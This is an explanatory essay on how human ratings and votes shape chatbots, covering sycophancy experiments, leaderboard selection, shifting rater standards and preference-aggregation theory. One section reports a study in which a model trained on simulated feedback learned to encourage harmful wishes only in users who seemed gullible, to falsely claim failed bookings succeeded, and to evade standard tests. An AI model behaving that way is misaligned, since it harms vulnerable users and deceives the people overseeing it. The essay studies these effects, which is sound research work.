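The users in OpenAI's test liked a sycophantic model, but a company's A/B test can't show which of the model's qualities they liked. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to be objective, putting accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain put all four through standard tests, then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned version.

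| | Objective | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after a user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a personal problem | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Respect rating, compared with the objective version | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction rating, compared with the objective version | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

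The ratings used five-point scales, so these are large differences. People also trusted the objective version less than the version without instructions. Yet in surveys, truthfulness is among the most common things people say they want from AI.

People rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the version without instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time. A search guided by these ratings would soon drop the objective version. The ratings would neither clearly favour nor prevent a further move to the strongly sycophantic version, even though that move cuts accuracy under pressure from 60% to 9%. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small preference, which repeated selection can amplify.

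The experiment doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in the standard tests and approval in the discussions, where the topics had no agreed answer. Their instructions also changed both tone and agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed more than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could make it more popular without making it less accurate.

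The effects on users were smaller than the differences in approval. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with little variation between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the version without instructions. The evidence for this difference weakened after a correction for the number of tests. In a second study, 198 other people each revised two emails with help from one version. Those who used the objective version expanded their drafts most, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

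These conversations were short and low-stakes, with about three exchanges each. Naveed and Fain cite experiments in other settings that found clearer harm. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions during a technical task.

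### When only a few users reward harm

Average ratings can also hide what happens to a minority. Williams and colleagues studied this by training a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. In each round, a second language model played the users, talking with the current model and rating its answers. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down, trained the model on them, and started the next round with the updated model. They trained it with a method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question.

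They built four settings in which honest or careful behaviour would cost the model approval.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
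| Advice on a risky choice | A user who made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

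Selection works this way because it compares answers given in similar circumstances. Suppose encouragement scores +1 with the susceptible 2% of users and −1 with everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement averages −0.96 and selection removes it. If the model can tell them apart, encouraging the susceptible users scores +1, regardless of how the other 98% would rate it.

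Someone who checks only overall behaviour could easily miss this. Training on the 2% did not change the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, since those tests contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but barely changed how the model treated susceptible users. When the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking.

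No real person gave any of this feedback. The researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful answers would please them, so it is unsurprising that harmful answers spread. The researchers concede that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic, but they argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harm, and that the model will find those users if it can recognise them.

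That reply is persuasive about the mechanism but less so about its likely size. The simulated users rated every conversation consistently, whereas Meta's users put a heart on one message in a thousand, so a real minority of 2% would send a much weaker and noisier signal. Williams and colleagues also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be influenced this way, but later criticism of its reading task has weakened that evidence. Their own experiment does show that approval from nearly everyone doesn't guarantee that the model treats the rest well. A test on real users would risk harming them, which the researchers give as one reason for not running it.

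### Public votes on whole models

Users can also choose between whole models. On Chatbot Arena, now run by the company LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers care about the ranking because it has become a common way to claim that a model is the best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

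Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points because each has received a limited number of votes. The highest score will, on average, be about 31 points above the versions' true level. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that nobody has selected scores this way. The researchers also submitted their own versions to the live site and found that entering several gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

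Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. One of its models, Maverick, then rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled people who had tried it and thought it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranked version may have differed from the public one, with adjustments that made it better at conversation.

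The Arena confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), saying Meta should have made clear that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

The Arena's operators rejected the wider criticism. The Decoder reports that they said the rankings reflect millions of real preferences, and that it is good if testing helps developers satisfy them. They added in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias from picking the best score soon disappears, because a published model keeps collecting new votes. They also promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions before release. LMArena's (2025) policy, updated in September of that year, limits the ranking to models that are generally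 available.

The argument about fresh votes holds for lucky scores. If the winning version was no better than the other nine, its score should fall as votes come in. The new policy also makes it harder to rank one model and release another. But testing several versions also finds the one voters like best, and fresh votes will confirm that choice whether voters like it for its accuracy or its charm. Now that every developer may test several versions, the ranking is fairer between companies, but the selection pressure towards whatever wins votes is probably stronger.

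## Do the judges' own standards change during the search?

New votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but only if judges still want what they wanted when the first votes came in. Judges may learn what they want by looking at answers, in which case their later judgements are better than their earlier ones. The answers may also change what judges want, so that the search partly creates the approval that guides it. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because in both a judge accepts answers they would have rejected earlier.

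### Criteria that emerge during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners spend up to 40 minutes building automatic checks for a language model's answers. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each person or thing. Participants marked answers good or bad. A program called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several checks for each, and kept the checks that agreed best with the participant's marks.

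Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad answer they hadn't thought of, though EvalGen didn't let them do so until they had finished and started again. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for example, had a rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. At first they rejected any answer with an exception, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" should count when the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

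Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Participants needed criteria to grade answers, but had to grade answers to discover some of them. They couldn't settle everything in advance, because some criteria concerned faults that they noticed only in this model's answers. Even people who graded a few answers first went on refining their criteria, and some participants went back to change earlier grades. Teachers do much the same when common mistakes lead them to revise a marking scheme. The researchers doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria permanently, since a new model or prompt can bring new kinds of answers.

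Early and late grades in a search loop may follow different standards. One participant twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A reward model trained on those marks would learn a standard the person had already given up.

Noticing a new fault is clearly an improvement in judgement. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to classify. The two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to match the quality of this model's answers. The study did not show them answers from a better model, which could have helped to distinguish these explanations, because a return to the strict rule would suggest that they had lowered their standard. The study had nine experienced participants and mostly one task, so it shows that standards can change during grading, but not how often or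 how much they change in general.

### Opinions that move towards a writing assistant

The clearest evidence that a language model can influence its users comes from experiments on writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

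People were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side in their text. Some of them may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, so the survey that followed is more informative. In it, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved the average by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 would move an average person to about the 59th percentile of the control group.

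These shifts are small, but the writing took only about six minutes on average. Most people did not notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

After the task, the researchers also asked people what they had believed before it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar on average, but the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A judge may therefore be unable to report a change in their standard, because their memory of the old one has changed too. Ratings saved from the first round are a more reliable record than the judge's memory.

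The team found a similar shift when it repeated the experiment on a second topic, and in 2023 was still studying how long the effect lasts, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

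All these surveys were taken right after the writing, so they don't show whether the new opinions lasted a week. They also measured opinions on public issues, not how people grade a model's answers. Someone whose opinion of social media has improved would probably give a higher rating to an answer in its favour, but the experiments didn't test this. Digital Watch reports that ready-made arguments changed people's views less than suggestions they worked into their own text. Raters mostly read, so their views may shift less than writers' views do.

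### A model in which preferences follow the output

Small shifts could still matter if they build up over many rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which each model learns from people's picks. Earlier work had analysed this loop with fixed preferences, and this paper lets the preferences change too. Every answer has a list of numbers describing its features, such as tone or topic, and a matching list describes what the users like. Each round then runs as follows.

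1. The model produces K answers.
2. Each answer earns a reward equal to the match between the two lists. To compute it, multiply each feature by the users' liking for that feature and add up the results. Wei and colleagues scale the lists so that the reward lies between −1 and 1.
3. Users pick an answer, with chances proportional to e^(τ × reward). The number τ sets how sharply they discriminate.
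4. The developer trains the next model on the picks, with or without reference data from outside the loop.
5. The users' preferences move a fraction of the way towards the new model's average output:

new preferences = (1 − a) × old preferences + a × average features of the new model's answers.

The number a is the adaptation rate. When it is zero, users' preferences never change, and the loop ends with the answers they liked best at the start. With a positive rate, the loop can end with different answers.

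Suppose a model writes formal answers 90% of the time and casual ones 10% of the time. A formal answer has features (1, 0) and a casual one has features (0, 1). Users start with preferences of (0.4, 0.6), so they mildly prefer casual answers. With very many samples per pick and τ = 1, the share of formal answers changes as follows.

| Adaptation rate | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
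| 0 | 90% | 77% | 55% | 14% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 64% | 34% |
| 20% | 90% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

When their preferences are fixed or change slowly, users gradually get the casual answers they wanted. When their preferences change at the 20% rate, users see so many formal answers that they prefer them after two rounds, and casual answers never recover. The users and their initial tastes are the same in all three rows, so the outcome depends on whether the model changes faster than their tastes do.

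Wei and colleagues prove that a loop trained only on picks has at least as many end states as there are possible answers. Each answer has its own end state, in which the model produces only that answer and users' preferences match its features exactly. The picks then leave the model unchanged, and the model's output leaves the preferences unchanged. The starting point determines which end state the loop reaches. An answer with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely, which the researchers call lock-in. Mixing in enough reference data leaves only one end state.

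The proof of lock-in applies only when users' preferences already lie close to the answer's features and the answer makes up more than three quarters of the output at the start. The example and the experiments show that a loop can lock in from much weaker beginnings, but the theorem can't be used to predict which answer will win in those cases.

### Planes, cats and sports stories

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 pictures. In each round, an image generator made 10,000 pictures, a formula simulating users' choices picked 5,000, and the generator trained on those. When the simulated users began with a preference for planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to more than 95% after 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. With a second type of image generator, the pictures shifted the same way but more slowly, reaching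 about 59% planes after ten rounds in each of three runs.

The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and four kinds of news story. When the initial preference was for sports, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output after ten rounds. An initial preference for science and technology led to those stories instead.

Changes in preference hardly mattered in these runs, because the adaptation rate was only 1%. After 20 rounds, the original preference still makes up 82% of the current one. A fixed preference for planes should have had the same result, and Ferbach and colleagues had already produced a collapse to planes with one. The experiments therefore confirm that the starting preference decides the outcome when the model starts with an even mix. They don't show users who wanted something else coming to prefer the model's output, as they do in the example with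 formal answers.

Changing preferences delayed the lock-in in one additional run, which had an adaptation rate of 30%. The users' taste for planes at first faded towards the even mix of pictures they were seeing, which weakened the selection. As planes became more common, the taste returned and planes spread faster.

The real generator also matched the picks less closely than the theory assumes. When the researchers lowered τ from 5 to 1, the classes stayed close to balanced, whereas in the idealised loop planes would still dominate well within 20 rounds at that strength of preference.

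No people took part, so the change in preferences is an assumption of the model, not a finding. Wei and colleagues cite the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues to support it, but a shift measured after six minutes of writing is weak evidence of the rate over months of use. The direction of the change is also uncertain. In the model, seeing more of something always pulls people's tastes towards it, but a person who has seen a thousand planes may be tired of them, and that boredom would work against lock-in.

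### Initial, current and final preferences

In the example with an adaptation rate of 20%, users' average reward over ten rounds rises from 0.42 to 0.91 when scored by their current preferences, but falls from 0.42 to 0.40 when scored by their original ones. A developer who reports the rise to 0.91 can claim a great success, although users end up with fewer of the answers they originally preferred.

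In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences can change. In their formal model, a person's scores depend on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He objects at first and scores this −100. Once the system has made him a believer, he scores each further item +100.

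If each moment is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, three items total −100 + 100 + 100, or +100, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. This standard may seem fair, since Bob is the one living through each moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

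Using Bob's final preferences favours conversion even more, because his early objection no longer counts. Once converted, he approves of the change, so converting him is worthwhile even for a single item. People often do judge better in hindsight, but under this standard a view changed by successful persuasion counts as much as one changed by wisdom. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary RLHF, where raters compare answers after reading them. If an answer persuades a rater of something false, the rater scores it according to that changed opinion.

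Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the best strategy is to keep him a believer and reconvert him if he ever changes his mind. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him one, even though he now scores every step at −10.

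Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead and uses Bob's current preferences will leave him alone, because the first item loses 100 points. But the same system will choose clickbait, which pleases the user immediately and loses their trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each one either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Under that standard, the system could not act at all in Bob's case.

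These are constructed examples with numbers chosen to make the conflict sharp, so they don't show how often real systems face it. They explain why it is hard to tell learning from being shaped using only scores. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can look benign in a different story. If the items were piano exercises that a child first hates and later loves, many people would call the influence good teaching. A developer needs some view of which influences are legitimate, and can't get it from ratings.

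### Raters under stress

Judges' standards might also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes what paid raters reward. They suspect that raters under strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and are slow to turn to anything else. This would be a change within a rater over time, unlike lasting differences between raters.

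The proposal is a hypothesis without data of its own, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who rate chatbots. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, many of whom have faced disturbing material, high daily quotas and little support. Some raters may move between that work and comparing chatbot answers, and some of the conversations they compare are about abuse or self-harm.

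Their arithmetic shows why a modest effect could matter. Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% overall, which is a lead of 0.12 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. In RLHF with a penalty strength of β = 0.1, that lead multiplies the validating answer's odds against the other answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

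Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, because the average would stay at 53%. Checking whether raters agree could also miss it, since people under the same pressure may shift together. The shared pressure also makes the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

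Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the time they have spent exposed to the material.
2. The validating style is strongest in models' answers about trauma or loneliness and weakest in answers to neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, differ most on questions about trauma.
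4. When a user is in distress, affected models give more validation relative to redirection.
5. When a message falls between a safety refusal and a plea for support, such as one about suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. Outsiders can test some of the others on public models, but a positive result would be weak evidence of stress, because a company may have made its chatbot comforting on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list this alternative themselves. They also say that it would count against their hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines.

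A company could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same pairs of answers before and after several weeks of work. It would assign some raters at random to distressing conversations and the rest to ordinary ones, with equal hours and pay. If only the first group chose the validating answers more often the second time, neither practice nor ordinary tiredness could explain the change.

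## Whose preferences count when judges disagree?

Raters can disagree with each other even if their own standards never change, because people want different things from a chatbot. A developer who trains one model for everyone has to combine the raters' conflicting choices into a single target, and the way the developer combines them determines whose choices matter most.

### Who decides in practice

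The developer decides first, by writing the instructions that tell raters what to reward. A vendor or online platform then recruits the raters, and quality checks remove some of them. Finally, a formula merges the judgements of those who remain.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers. This test removes careless applicants, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

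An agreement rate can't show why raters disagree. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if every rater picked answer A in 84% of readings, but also if 84% of raters always picked A and the other 16% always picked B. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, because raters with firm preferences would repeat their answers.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare the raters behind three public datasets.

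| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The 115 people behind HH-RLHF each made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, so a few dozen people with similar tastes could have shifted the whole dataset. With one rater per prompt, nobody can check whether a second rater would have chosen differently.

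Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment with raters hired through a data-labelling platform, who earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. The raters completed training and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations. Auditing explanations lets researchers keep a rater who gives a sensible reason for an unusual view, whom a test of agreement with other raters would exclude.

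### How far people differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked them what they wanted from a chatbot. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening messages, received up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers did not define a good answer, because they wanted to record people's own standards. The sample includes 300 people from Britain and 300 from the United States, each group roughly matched to its country's census, but the sample as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

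Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a chatbot to match their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' backgrounds also partly predicted what they talked about, although every topic attracted a mixed group. Two groups may therefore rate answers differently because they asked different questions, rather than because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing everyone's questions from the same set of 60 everyday requests, such as one for travel tips. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw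 20 of the requests and picked one of four answers to each.

The researchers had prepared three of the four answers to differ in values, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer. On many requests, one of the three was traditional, one secular, and one balanced between them. On others, the contrast was between personal freedom and security. In every country, people's average position was close to balanced, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Nationality is therefore a weak guide to what a particular person prefers.

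Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. That figure excludes the times people picked the ordinary model answer, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% were dissatisfied with what models write.

Similarity between models limits which preferences raters can express. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional answer, so a rater who wanted one usually couldn't choose it. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

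The variety of the candidate answers also affected what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's answers as if it held one particular set of values, then trained models on its choices. When it chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed those values hardly more often than before. Models trained on its choices among deliberately varied answers from one model beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but not that people would like the outcome.

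### What diverse raters have in common

If people differ this much, a model trained for each person might do far better than one trained for everybody. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was trained on that person's own ratings, another was trained on everybody's ratings combined, the third had only a written description of the person, and the fourth was the ordinary Llama model.

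People preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the version trained on everybody's ratings. This may be partly because PRISM has only about 19 comparisons per person, among answers that differed little in values. The small gap therefore doesn't show that people want the same thing.

Training on the ratings also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The ratings came from people in dozens of countries, so recruiting a more varied group did not stop the models from drifting towards seeking approval. Averaging raters' choices does not remove a taste for flattery if the raters share it.

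Simulated raters reproduce this variety poorly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, and it ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the people did. But it predicted each person's judgements much less accurately than that person's own repeated judgements did, and the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones.

### Three winners from the same 100 raters

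Even with fixed raters and fixed answers, the form of the question can change the result. Suppose 100 raters compare a flattering, a balanced and a blunt comment on a poem:

- 45 rank them flattering, balanced, blunt.
- 35 rank them blunt, balanced, flattering.
- 20 rank them balanced, blunt, flattering.

| What the developer asks | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Which is your favourite? | Flattering 45, blunt 35, balanced 20 | Flattering |
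| Which of these two is better? | Balanced beats flattering 55 to 45 and blunt 65 to 35 | Balanced |
| Which is your favourite, with a second vote between the top two? | Blunt beats flattering 55 to 45 | Blunt |

The flattering comment would lose to either of the others in a direct comparison. It wins the first vote only because the 55 people who like it least split their votes between the other two.

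Midjourney users, who pick one image out of four, answer something like the first question, while RLHF raters usually answer the second. Thumbs-up ratings can produce either result. If everyone approves only their favourite, the flattering comment wins with 45 thumbs-up. If everyone approves their top two, the balanced comment wins with all 100.

### What one reward model computes

A developer who fits a single reward model to raters with different preferences is also using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count if raters see every pair equally often and the developer has unlimited data. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers.

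For the 100 raters, the balanced comment has a Borda count of (55% + 65%)/2, or 60%. The flattering comment has (45% + 45%)/2 and the blunt one (55% + 35%)/2, so both have 45%. The reward model's fitted scores are 0.41 for the balanced comment and 0 for each of the others, so it scores the flattering and blunt comments equally even though 55 of the 100 raters prefer the blunt one to the flattering one.

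*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that the voting rule is still the Borda count under DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

The Borda count doesn't account for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that including this information makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and fifty points better for the other 20%. The answer improves by 9.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons with an answer that leaves the information out, so training removes the information.

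This discounting can also protect people, since it makes it harder for a small group with extreme wishes to determine the result. If disagreement varies in the same way for every answer, like ordinary noise, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the correct order from anonymous comparisons, however many people make them.

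Conflicting instructions can divide raters too. The HH-RLHF raters judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts. One trained on both kinds of judgement did so for 25%, because the harmful answers were often the more "helpful" ones.

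Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 51 raters rank the balanced comment first, the blunt one second and the flattering one third, while another 49 swap the first two. The balanced comment wins with a Borda count of 75.5%, compared with 74.5% for the blunt one. If the 49 pretend to like the balanced comment least, its count falls to 51% and the blunt comment wins. A paid rater who will never use the chatbot has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

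### How far the average can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit a training method can lose by learning from comparisons. Each person in their analysis has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, people may get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had.

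People choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by τ (β in the paper), which again sets how sharply they distinguish between answers. With τ = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. In a comparison with another answer, the first group picks it 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so it wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 50%, of comparisons. The results look the same as if nobody had any preference, even though the special answer is worth two and a half times as much on average.

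When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(τ/2) × (1 + e^−τ) / (1 − e^−τ),

which is 2.5 for τ = 5. For RLHF without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion grows at least in proportion to τ but never exceeds the square of this formula, or 6.4 for τ = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with τ.

The example of the 100 raters shows why the limit matters. Suppose 60% of the comments shown to them are balanced, 20% flattering and 20% blunt. Flattering and blunt comments are then compared mostly with balanced ones, which flattering comments beat 45% of the time and blunt comments 35%. Overall, flattering comments win 45% of their comparisons and blunt ones 40%, so the reward model now scores flattering comments higher. If the model being trained almost never writes balanced comments, the KL limit can keep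 them rare. Training then favours flattery over bluntness, even though 55 of the raters prefer bluntness.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not scoring answers. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. For the 100 raters, that is the balanced comment, or the blunt one if balanced comments are unavailable. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the formula above, with or without a KL limit.

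These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real training comes to them. The exponential result also requires that raters compare answers very different from those the model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the model itself, as they do when a developer collects fresh judgements in each round. Nash learning also keeps any mistake that most raters share, because it improves only how their votes are combined.

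The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena's ranking, which merges votes from people with very different tasks. The top model may not be the most useful on average. The Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that the choice of which models to compare can change the ranking.

### When disagreement enters a retraining loop

A loop that retrains on people's picks can treat intense preferences in the opposite way from a reward model. In the analysis by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, each answer's weight is the average of e^score over people's judgements, so a person's contribution to that weight grows exponentially with the score they give the answer.

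In the example with τ = 5, the special answer scores 5 with a fifth of people and 0 with the rest, so its average weight is 0.2 × e^5 + 0.8, or 30.5. The other answers have a weight of 1.5. When each pick is made from very many samples, the special answer's share relative to the others grows about twentyfold in one round, whereas a reward model fitted to the same people's comparisons would score all the answers equally. Picking favours the answer with the higher average utility here, but it would also favour an answer that a fifth of people loved and everyone else found harmful.

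Reference data can restrain such a takeover, but guaranteeing stability requires a lot of it. When people choose among K answers, the proof by Zhao and colleagues requires reference data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of each round's training data, which means more than half for pairs and more than three quarters for sets of four. Above this threshold, the loop settles on one final distribution, and small errors in people's scores move it only slightly. Zhao and colleagues don't know whether a loop with less reference data would also settle, though a much smaller share can be enough when people pick from a very large number of samples.

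### Stated principles or observed preferences

Some researchers would rely less on votes. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should train systems to follow stated principles, and should not train them before release to match observed human behaviour. One of their examples is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written guidelines.

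Their main argument is statistical. The people who rate answers are not a random sample of the people a system will affect, and those who decline to take part may differ from those who accept. Raters also tend to agree with statements and to favour the first or last option they see. Collecting more ratings in the same way does not reduce these biases, and training builds them into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

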